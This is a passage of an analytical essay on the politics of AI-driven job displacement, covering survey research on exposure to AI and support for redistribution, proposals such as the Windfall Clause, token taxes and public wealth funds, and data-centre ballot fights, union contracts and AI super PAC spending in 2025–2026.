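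| Current salary | Effect of the tax now | Risk at which the tax pays, if every pound matters equally | Risk at which the tax pays, if pounds matter more to the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | +£1,500 | Any | Any |
| £40,000 | None | Any above zero | Any above zero |
| £70,000 | −£3,000 | 60% | 31% |
| £80,000 | −£4,000 | 67% | 35% |

A solicitor who sees a one in four chance of losing her job to AI could therefore be worried and still vote against the tax. If AI first raises her salary to £80,000, she would need to be more worried than before to change her mind. A call-centre worker on £25,000 gains from the tax whether or not they lose their job to AI. The two could have the same exposure score and fear of replacement but opposite interests in redistribution.

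Lall's result may reflect people's current income more than their hopes about AI. Knotz (2025), in *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, used several rounds of the European Social Survey and separated exposure to AI from complementarity, which is how far AI helps people in an occupation rather than replacing them. People whose jobs combined high exposure with high complementarity were less supportive of both redistribution and right-wing populist parties, as Lall would predict. But this link was stronger two decades ago, when AI could do very little professional work, so the exposure and complementarity scores must partly reflect how well paid and well educated people already were.

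*How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* used three rounds of a survey covering 26 European countries and found, unlike Knotz, that people in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties. It measured exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the abilities described in AI patents. Knotz drew on the same survey series, so much of the disagreement may come from the different ways the two studies decided which workers were exposed.

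Professionals may also see themselves as different from the people redistribution is meant to help. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, notes that graduates tend to attribute success at work to effort. Someone who believes they earned their salary through years of study may think of benefits as meant for other people, even when their own job is no safer than a warehouse worker's. This attitude is hard to separate from self-interest because people with high salaries usually have the strongest reason to think they deserve them.

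### How people respond when they see what AI can do

Experience with AI can move people to the left without making them afraid for their jobs. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom used generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk afterwards and became more positive about the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left.

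Haslberger and colleagues conclude that concern for society outweighed self-interest. Someone might find a chatbot useful, feel safe at work and still realise that it could replace many other people. This conclusion is compatible with Lall's finding, because a well-paid professional might move slightly to the left after using AI and still oppose redistribution more than most people do. But this concern is sympathy for those who might lose from AI, which differs from the awareness of a shared position that Marx had in mind.

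A threat to a person's own job has a different effect. In an experiment that Anelli and others published in 2025, workers watched videos of AI performing the main task of their occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected workers' support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, workers who feared automation wanted more redistribution. Workers who favour restrictions but not redistribution want to keep their jobs, like the people in the 2022 survey who would rather slow technology down than receive compensation.

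Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians could mobilise people over AI. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician. Among those who read no statement, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene.

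The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. All three statements (pessimistic, optimistic and balanced) slightly increased support for redistribution, including the one that promised new jobs and higher productivity. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because each had most influence on people who had believed the opposite. AI would therefore have been a poor issue in 2024 for a politician who wanted to excite supporters and divide them from opponents.

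The petitions also show that people may do little about an issue that worries them. About 43 per cent of participants said they would sign one of the three on offer, but only around 3 per cent followed the link and signed. Olson's theory predicts this gap, since one more signature makes almost no difference. More than half of those who signed chose the petition that called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers, while 36 per cent chose the one that called only for protection.

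### Where party and age predict opinion better than income

National polls show that Americans have become hostile to AI, but the hostility does not come mainly from one economic class. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of respondents to an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos said AI was bad for society, and 42 per cent said it was good. Respondents were evenly divided about whether it was good or bad for them personally.

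The wording of the question affects these figures. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 adults in February what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Only 40 per cent said negative, but about three in ten chose "equally positive and negative", an answer for which the ABC poll left almost no room. Questions about speed give more consistent results. About two-thirds of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too fast, and 2 per cent thought too slowly. In October, 64 per cent said "too fast" in another poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

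Party makes a large difference. The table combines the ABC poll with a September poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View of AI | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% | ABC News |
| There is a high risk that it will increase economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% | ABC News |
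| There is a high risk that it will cause human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% | ABC News |
| Its risks are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov |

The widest gap, 30 points, is about inequality. ABC News found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality, whereas a theory of class would predict a division between rich and poor. Majorities in every income group and in both parties also saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Income is only a rough guide to class, but if AI were feared mainly by people with little to fall back on, that fear should be more common among people on low incomes.

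Opinion also changes with the party in power. In the Pew survey, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points from 2024, to 74 per cent. Among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which explains these opposite movements better than any effect of AI on either party's voters. A partisan gap also appeared in confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, a question on which the parties had not differed meaningfully two years earlier.

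Young adults are more negative about AI than older people, although they use it more. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Young people in exposed jobs have probably lost more work than their older colleagues, so their negative view could look like the start of a movement based on economic interest.

Other polls make that interpretation less convincing. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), most people of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but younger people were somewhat less likely to do so. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that people aged 18 to 29 were also slightly less pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy. Young people's hostility also seems to have other sources. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*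 (Park, 2026) describes an October survey of 5,273 adults in which young people drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education.

Views of AI also differ by sex and country. In the King's College London survey, 30 per cent of men said AI was a positive for humanity, as did 52 per cent of male university students. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a poll of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe.

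### Whether losing work would change this

Most research on politics and AI concerns people who might lose their jobs, because few people say they have already lost one to AI. Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job* describes a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, in which 4 per cent of British workers said this had happened to them. A survey of 1,000 workers would include about 40 such people. If half of them supported a party, the true share could easily be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent, so an ordinary opinion poll is of little use for measuring how displaced workers vote.

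Asking people whether they have lost a job to AI also misses young people firms never hired. A graduate whose applications all fail may never know whether AI was the reason.

Inglese studied people closer to this situation, using a survey that repeatedly questioned the same British voters between 2017 and 2024. These voters had been students before ChatGPT appeared. Inglese estimated how AI had affected the prospects of graduates in 18 fields, based on the occupations they usually entered, how exposed those occupations were and how many vacancies employers advertised. Inglese then tested whether people's politics changed as prospects in their field got worse.

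People exposed to AI moved slightly to the left. On two of three measures of exposure, a substantially greater threat from AI (one standard deviation) raised support for redistribution by 0.014 to 0.019 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one or two people in every hundred moving up by one point. On the same two measures, people facing a greater threat also described their politics as further left, by an equally small amount.

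Changes in voting were weaker still. There was no sign that threatened graduates turned to Reform UK, the main party of the radical right, and Labour gained in only one of several tests. Higher interest rates and other factors may also have reduced vacancies in some of these fields. The results give some reason to think that disappointed graduates would want more redistribution, which would bring their views closer to those of lower-paid workers, but they do not suggest that many had changed political allegiance by 2024.

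AI may have influenced more votes by creating jobs. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Where AI's share of job vacancies rose by about 0.1 per cent, the Democratic vote share was 3.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

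Antoniades and colleagues attribute this partly to moderate voters who rewarded the party in the White House for a strong local economy. AI jobs also attracted educated people, who tend to vote Democratic. Neither explanation involves workers seeing themselves as winners or losers from AI. The effect seems too large for such a small change in hiring. AI jobs may have been most common in places that were prospering for other reasons, although the researchers controlled for robots, imports and the pandemic. Because Democrats held the presidency, the result cannot show whether an AI boom helps the left in general or whichever party is in power.

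Large job losses would settle some disagreements about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them prominent in technology. The guests disagreed about employment mostly because they had different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. For example, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over whether the gains would go to a few people and whether the labour market would recover without government help.

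Altman and Dalio disagreed about some points that evidence could eventually settle. Koçak and colleagues found that they also disagreed about whether the change would be worth the instability, and whether governments should act if people gained on average. A shareholder and a displaced clerk could accept the same unemployment figures and still give opposite answers to both questions.

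## Proposals for sharing the gains, 2019–2026

Researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed ways for those who gain from AI to compensate those who lose. The proposals differ in who pays, who receives the money, when it arrives and who could cancel the payments.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | When | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | People in any country | Once profits are enormous | A company that breaks its pledge |
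| Tax on robots, computing or AI use | AI companies and their customers | Whoever the government chooses | Once the tax is law | The legislature |
| Public wealth fund | Shareholders of AI companies | Citizens | Yearly, once the fund owns shares | The legislature or the fund's managers |
| Guaranteed income | Taxpayers | Everyone | Regularly | The legislature |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | Workers who move to a lower-paid job | For a limited time after the move | The legislature |
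| Union contract | Employers | Union members | During the contract | Employers, when it expires |

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding pledge to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share would rise with profit, as in an income tax, with brackets set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would give nothing from profit up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profit between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything above that.

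The paper's example is a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. In total it would owe $488 billion, just under 10 per cent of its profit. The table applies the same brackets to a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly the present size.

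| Company's annual profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | Nothing | 0% |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

The clause would raise little if the gains went to many companies. One company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe $371 billion, but five companies with $600 billion each would owe only $24 billion between them, even if workers had lost the same amount in both cases. A company close to the 20 per cent bracket would also have a reason to split itself up.

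Signing a pledge to share windfall profits is cheap while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a company had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, and estimated the present cost of that risk at about $650 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time because nobody knew they would eventually bring him more than $5.3 billion. A company that already expects a windfall would give up far more by signing.

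O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better, but a pledge needs only the consent of individual companies, not a majority of voters, and the money can go to people in other countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle course in case taxes fall short. The clause's main weakness is enforcement. Careful drafting could close some loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a company that decides to break it.

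### Taxes on robots, computing and AI use

A tax applies to every company, whether or not it wants to share its gains. A robot tax would charge firms for machines that replace workers, a computing tax for AI chips, and a token tax for the use of AI models, which companies measure in tokens, or short pieces of text.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax that would be added when a company sells the use of its model, much as shops add sales tax. A country could then tax AI used there even if the data centre is abroad. Auditors would first work from outside the system to check the number of tokens, and would later examine the system itself.

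The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that countries cap the total number of robots and amount of computing power, auction permits that companies must buy before building the machines, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, think permits would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines.

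AI companies have also suggested taxes on themselves. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) made proposals that the company called "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, they included higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate taxes on sustained returns from AI, and taxes related to automated labour. OpenAI did not commit to paying a particular amount.

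### Public wealth funds and citizens' shares

Governments could also acquire stakes in AI companies and pay citizens from the returns. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, but left open who would fund it. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman has elsewhere suggested a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of the market value of large companies, paid in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, the public would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

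The American senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the biggest AI companies to create a sovereign wealth fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders argues that the public deserves a stake because AI is based on the creative work of tens of millions of people. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the tax would apply to companies with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million. The fund would pay citizens 5 per cent of its value each year. If it held the $7 trillion that Sanders expects, it would pay out $350 billion a year, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

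OpenAI has reportedly discussed a much smaller contribution, a 5 per cent stake for the US government (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). The stake would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation given by Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. A 5 per cent dividend on it would pay each American about $6 a year. Stan reported in June that Donald Trump also wanted Americans to own part of such companies, but that no legal mechanism for this existed.

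Critics suspect the companies' motives. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that OpenAI published its ideas as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits if investors believe its product will transform the economy and voters believe they will share in the profits. A wealth fund may still be a good idea, but the motive is a reason to judge companies by their binding commitments to pay.

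### Guaranteed incomes, wage insurance and bargaining rights

Growiec and colleagues report that experiments with a universal basic income have generally found little reduction in work and greater well-being, although no country has adopted one permanently. An experiment can give money to a few thousand people without raising anyone's taxes, so it cannot show how a national scheme would affect investment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), Dario Amodei said a basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He suggested paying for it by taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax.

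Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offered several policies for further study. The company's later *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) linked its proposals to the American unemployment rate, which Fortune (2026) reported as 4.3 per cent.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for citizens, wage insurance, training grants, and tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
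| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have exhausted it or cannot find a first job, and rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes, a basic income and wealth funds as options to study |

Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific taxes or ways of redistributing the money for the worst case. Unemployment may also be a poor trigger for policy, because it misses people who settle for worse work, such as a clerk whose pay has fallen by a third. Anthropic acknowledges this and recommends also watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income.

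Wage insurance would help the clerk. If she moved from a job paying $60,000 to one paying $40,000, insurance covering half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such a scheme can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less unemployment insurance and pay more income tax. It also cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Wage insurance would not help a graduate who has never had a job, or anyone if there are no jobs to move to.

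Bargaining rights would let workers negotiate their own terms, as the West Coast dockworkers did in 1960. After a nearly five-month strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America, a union of film and television writers, won a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI and from using AI output to reduce a writer's credit. The union won these terms without waiting for legislation, but a union contract protects only the people it covers, and employers have little reason to renew it if they no longer need those workers.

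### How the proposals perform as AI advances

Growiec and colleagues compared most of these policies at three stages of AI. They divided what the economy needs into physical equipment, human thinking and AI software. Equipment includes the computers and robots that the software runs on.

While AI is a tool, software still needs people. As software becomes plentiful and human work stays scarce, software's share of income rises at first, then shrinks towards zero, and inequality falls back towards its earlier level. Much the same happens when AI does some essential tasks alone, though more slowly, because people move into the tasks that remain. Once AI can do every essential task, human work is no longer scarce. Anyone with the hardware can copy software almost instantly, but someone has to build the computers and robots, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of those machines.

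| Policy | AI is a tool | AI does some essential tasks alone | AI does all essential tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens own a share of capital | Narrows gaps in ownership and income | Narrows both | Narrows both, and largely determines who gets what |
| Tax or permits on computers and robots, with a basic income | Narrows income gaps only | Narrows income gaps only | Narrows income gaps only, but strongly if the tax is high |
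| Land or energy tax, with a basic income | Weaker effect | Weaker effect | Closer to a tax on capital in the long run |
| Consumption tax, with a basic income | Weaker effect | Weaker effect, but useful in the transition | May fail if AI uses much of the output itself |
| Token tax, with a basic income | Helps at first, then fades | Helps at first, then fades | Helps at first, then fades |

The token tax does badly as a source of revenue because it falls on software. Suppose 10 per cent of national income goes to software and 40 per cent to equipment. A 20 per cent tax on each would raise 2 per cent of national income from software and 8 per cent from equipment. If software's share later fell to 1 per cent and equipment's rose to 95 per cent, the same tax would raise 0.2 per cent and 19 per cent. Irwin and colleagues are more optimistic about token taxes, and could be right if a few companies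 own all the best models and keep their prices high. Growiec and colleagues leave such market power out of their framework.

Growiec and colleagues prefer giving citizens capital over taxing it, because a tax leaves ownership concentrated and gives owners a reason to hide their capital or move it abroad. They would forbid citizens to sell these holdings or accumulate more. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who became very rich. Growiec and colleagues rank the policies by the direction of their effects but do not estimate how large a tax or a citizen's share would have to be.

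### A tax that repays the losers without reducing output

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. Some workers, such as translators and routine programmers, do work that AI can also do. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. Workers in a third group, such as doctors and teachers, neither do work that AI can do nor build AI, and their wages rise in line with output.

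Translators' wages can't rise above the price of AI, so they fall as AI gets cheaper. Engineers' wages rise faster than output, because employers in other industries must compete with AI companies for them. The table uses the simplest version of the model, with equal numbers of translators and engineers and no third group. An AI productivity of 1 is the level at which AI first becomes worth using.

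| AI productivity | Translator's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax on engineers that restores translators' pay | Tax that shares the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50,000 | £50,000 | None | None |
| 4 | £25,000 | £100,000 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | £12,500 | £200,000 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | £5,000 | £500,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

When AI productivity reaches 4, a 25 per cent tax takes £25,000 from each engineer and returns each translator to £50,000. The engineer keeps £75,000, so both are at least as well off as before, which passes the Pareto test. After that, the rate needed to compensate translators falls, because engineers' wages keep growing while translators have little of their wages left to lose. A government that wanted translators to share equally in the gains would have to keep raising the tax.

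In the model, the tax does not reduce output because everyone works the same amount regardless of pay. Employers pay the same wages as before, so the same people build the same AI. In reality, heavily taxed engineers might move abroad or retire early. Displaced workers in the model can also change jobs without costly retraining.

The assumption that people build the AI may matter even more. If AI takes over much of this work, more of the gains will go to the owners of chips and data centres. Jackson and Kanik say a government should then tax those owners too. But investors who expect such a tax may build fewer data centres.

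The model also casts doubt on two popular remedies. Retraining translators as engineers lets more people earn the higher wage, but does not narrow the gap between the two wages. If one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits cannot at first cover the workers' losses. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, profits become large enough only when AI is about six times as productive as when people began to use it. The Windfall Clause has the same problem, because workers could lose their jobs long before any company's profits reached 1 per cent of world output.

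### Why workers may not trust a promise to share

If losses come first, workers have to rely on a promise of later payment from people who may no longer need them. The right to vote made such a promise more believable in the nineteenth century because it let poorer people set taxes themselves.

Suppose a clerk could earn £30,000 a year for 25 years without AI, or £750,000 in total. With AI, she earns £25,000 a year for five years and then nothing, but the government promises her £40,000 a year for the other 20. She receives £925,000 in total if the government keeps its promise and £125,000 if it doesn't. If she cares only about her expected total income, she should accept AI only if she is at least about 78 per cent sure that the government will pay.

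Growiec and colleagues warn that capital owners would have an incentive to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own income. If capital income grew by 10 per cent a year and the basic income by 3 per cent, the basic income would lose nearly three-quarters of its value relative to capital income in twenty years, even if no one voted to cut it.

One proposal is to give people ownership while they can still strike and vote effectively. Anthropic wants to open investment accounts before disruption is visible, because the balances take time to grow. An account with $1,000 that grows by 7 per cent a year holds about $3,900 after twenty years, too little to replace a salary. At 30 per cent a year, it holds about $190,000. The accounts would pay best in an AI boom, when people might need them most, but would do little for someone who lost a job in the accounts' second year.

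Taking shares from millions of voters is harder than cutting a benefit, but a company can shrink the public's stake by issuing new shares to others or moving its best business into another firm. Sanders's bill would protect the public's stake when a company issues new shares by giving the government half of them. It would also require companies to separate their AI business from the rest, which would make the AI business easier to value but leave room for disputes about what belongs in it.

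A constitution could protect the payments from later governments. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* mentions Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue, as a possible model. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not its annual dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. A stronger guarantee would have to cover the payments and how fast they grow, and it would still depend on officials and police to enforce court rulings.

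A fund could instead keep its assets abroad, where its own government could not easily seize them, but foreign governments could. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Spreading the assets over many countries would reduce this risk, but if most of the profits from AI arise in one or two countries, the fund must either invest there or miss much of the gain.

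Early ownership seems the most promising of these proposals because people would receive their stakes while they still had leverage. It would be more secure if combined with constitutional protection and investments in several countries. None of this would help against a ruler whose machines could enforce orders without human soldiers or police.

### Growth, power and people in other countries

Whether sharing the gains slows AI depends on how a government does it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax on wages does not reduce output, whereas in the IMF model a 15 per cent tax on capital reduces it by more than a quarter. A one-time tax like Sanders's cannot undo past investment, though investors might fear another. His claim on new shares could do more damage, because a company would have to issue at least twice as many shares to raise the same money. That would hurt young companies that fund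 their growth by selling shares.

Some supporters of these policies want AI to slow down. Sanders says that Americans should be able to slow it, and Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 per cent. Anthropic wants such rules to apply to every company, since a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors.

Another objection is that an income does not restore the power that workers lose when they can no longer strike. Sanders's fund addresses this more directly than a basic income. According to Newsday, the fund would use its voting shares to block corporate decisions that hurt Americans. But a seven-member commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would cast those votes, so citizens would have influence only through elections. The government would also hold a 50% stake in companies it regulates.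 A safety rule that reduced profits would reduce every voter's dividend, which could turn the public against regulation.

The American proposals would also leave out most of the people affected by American AI. A wealth fund would pay nothing to call-centre workers in Manila who lost their jobs to an American company's software. A token tax would not help them either if the software served American customers, because the United States would collect the revenue. Growiec and colleagues point out that when foreigners own the machines, income gaps within a country may narrow because the profits go abroad, leaving the country more equal but poorer.

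The Windfall Clause could send money to such countries, but only if companies signed it and kept their word. An agreement between governments could require payments, but the countries whose companies had the most to lose would have to consent. Many of the people affected would also be hard to reach. Anthropic notes that only 52 per cent of the world's population has any form of social protection, and many countries with a system could not expand it quickly.

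## How the conflict has shaped AI politics and law, 2025–2026

The surveys found no class of AI losers ready to act together, but some people harmed by AI did organise in 2025 and 2026. The most successful were those who lived near data centres or feared they soon would. Unions won protection in a few industries where employers still needed their members. AI companies spent tens of millions of dollars on elections with little visible return. People who had lost office work to AI, or had never found any, built no comparable movement.

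### Who pays for a data centre

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, and the local utility may have to build new lines and substations to supply it. Suppose these cost $200 million and the utility has 500,000 other customers. If the utility charges those customers instead of the data centre's owner, each pays $400. If the owner agrees to pay in instalments but abandons the project after paying $50 million, the other customers could owe $300 each for equipment nobody needs.

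A data centre can also lower other people's bills if it stays for decades and pays part of the cost of the existing grid. Whether it does depends on contracts and the regulators who approve them, so residents have something specific to fight over. The political scientist Saunders (2026) observes in *AIPolitics 29* that a household can see its stake in this without first taking a side on superintelligence.

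Local opposition had blocked several projects by the end of 2025. In August the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large development called Project Blue. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis the following month, and Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October. Such defeats do not always end a project. Project Blue's developer went ahead with plans outside the city, so the burdens may fall on different neighbours.

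At the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one of 41 local ballot measures involving data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and three others banned all data centres. A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

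Some of these votes were advisory, and most took place where opponents had already organised, so they are not a representative sample of national opinion. But in a poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote. Majorities that large usually need support from both parties.

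Voters objected to data centres because of higher electricity bills, noise, and demand for water and land. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also lists voters' wish for local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. These costs fall on everyone nearby, whatever their class.

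The dispute looks more like class conflict when public money is involved. Texas exempts data centres from its sales tax, at a projected cost to the state approaching $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same politicians close their schools for lack of money and give billions to data centres. Here the divide is between people who rely on public services and the owners of companies, wherever they live.

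Electricity prices have also changed who regulates the industry. In Georgia, where utility bills had become a major issue, Democrats won two seats on the five-member Public Service Commission in 2025 and a third in November 2026. That gave them control of the body that approves electricity rates for the first time since 1996.

Olson's theory helps explain why the neighbours organised before displaced workers did. Each neighbour has a lot to lose, they can meet at the town hall, and their opponent is a named company with a planning application. They also have leverage that doesn't depend on their jobs, because the company needs the town's permission. But like the dockworkers, who could sell each work rule only once, they lose most of this leverage once the building is finished.

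### What unions have won

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. The following February, union members ratified a six-year contract that raises pay by 62 per cent and bars fully automated equipment. The West Coast union had accepted machines in return for payment in 1960, but these dockworkers used similar power to refuse some of them. The dispute was mostly about cranes and gates rather than AI, but it shows that a union with control over ports could still win.

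Video game performers struck for eleven months over AI copies of their voices and movements. The contract they ratified in July 2025 requires employers to get a performer's consent to make such a copy. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, when a studio could otherwise keep producing new lines in a striking actor's voice. Marx described employers who installed machines to defeat strikes, and the union negotiated an advance limit on using AI this way.

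Unions have had more trouble getting laws passed. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He thought it was too broad. In 2023 and 2024, he had vetoed bills backed by the Teamsters union that would have required a human in heavy driverless trucks. The state's unions have far more members than its AI companies have staff, but they could not overcome the vetoes.

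These contracts also do not cover most of the people who have lost from AI so far, such as graduates who could not find jobs and call-centre workers in Manila.

### Where the campaign money went

AI companies and investors organised much faster than workers, but on opposing sides. They worked through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

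GZERO Media reported that Leading the Future had raised $125 million and had borrowed its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, helped elect more than 50 candidates in 2024. One aim was to frighten legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs wanted to block state rules and punish the politicians who promoted them.

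AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to writer Molly White's tracker. The table draws on Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Alex Bores from Leading the Future, about $15m for him from Public First | Bores lost |
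| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for the Republican, Darline Graham, from groups favouring light regulation or data centres | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26m for the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, from Leading the Future's network, and $0.86m for the Republican, Scott Singer, from Public First's | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | $0.6m against the Republican, Gabe Evans, from Public First's network | Evans lost |
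| North Carolina 1st District | $0.5m for the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in her primary from Leading the Future, then $0.6m against her from the Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |

The New York primary accounted for more than a quarter of the $79 million. Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, which made the result less of a warning to other legislators. In June, Fortune reported that the companies had received very little for their money across 35 elections, but it quoted one industry observer who thought it was too early to judge either side's strategy.

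In Florida, the network that favours light regulation supported the Democrat, and the network that favours safeguards supported the Republican. This is hard to explain as a conflict between capital and labour, or between the two parties. Both networks represent parts of the same industry, and a displaced worker had no particular reason to prefer either.

The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, came closest to representing labour. It spent $612,000 in North Carolina, less than 1% of what the AI super PACs spent nationally.

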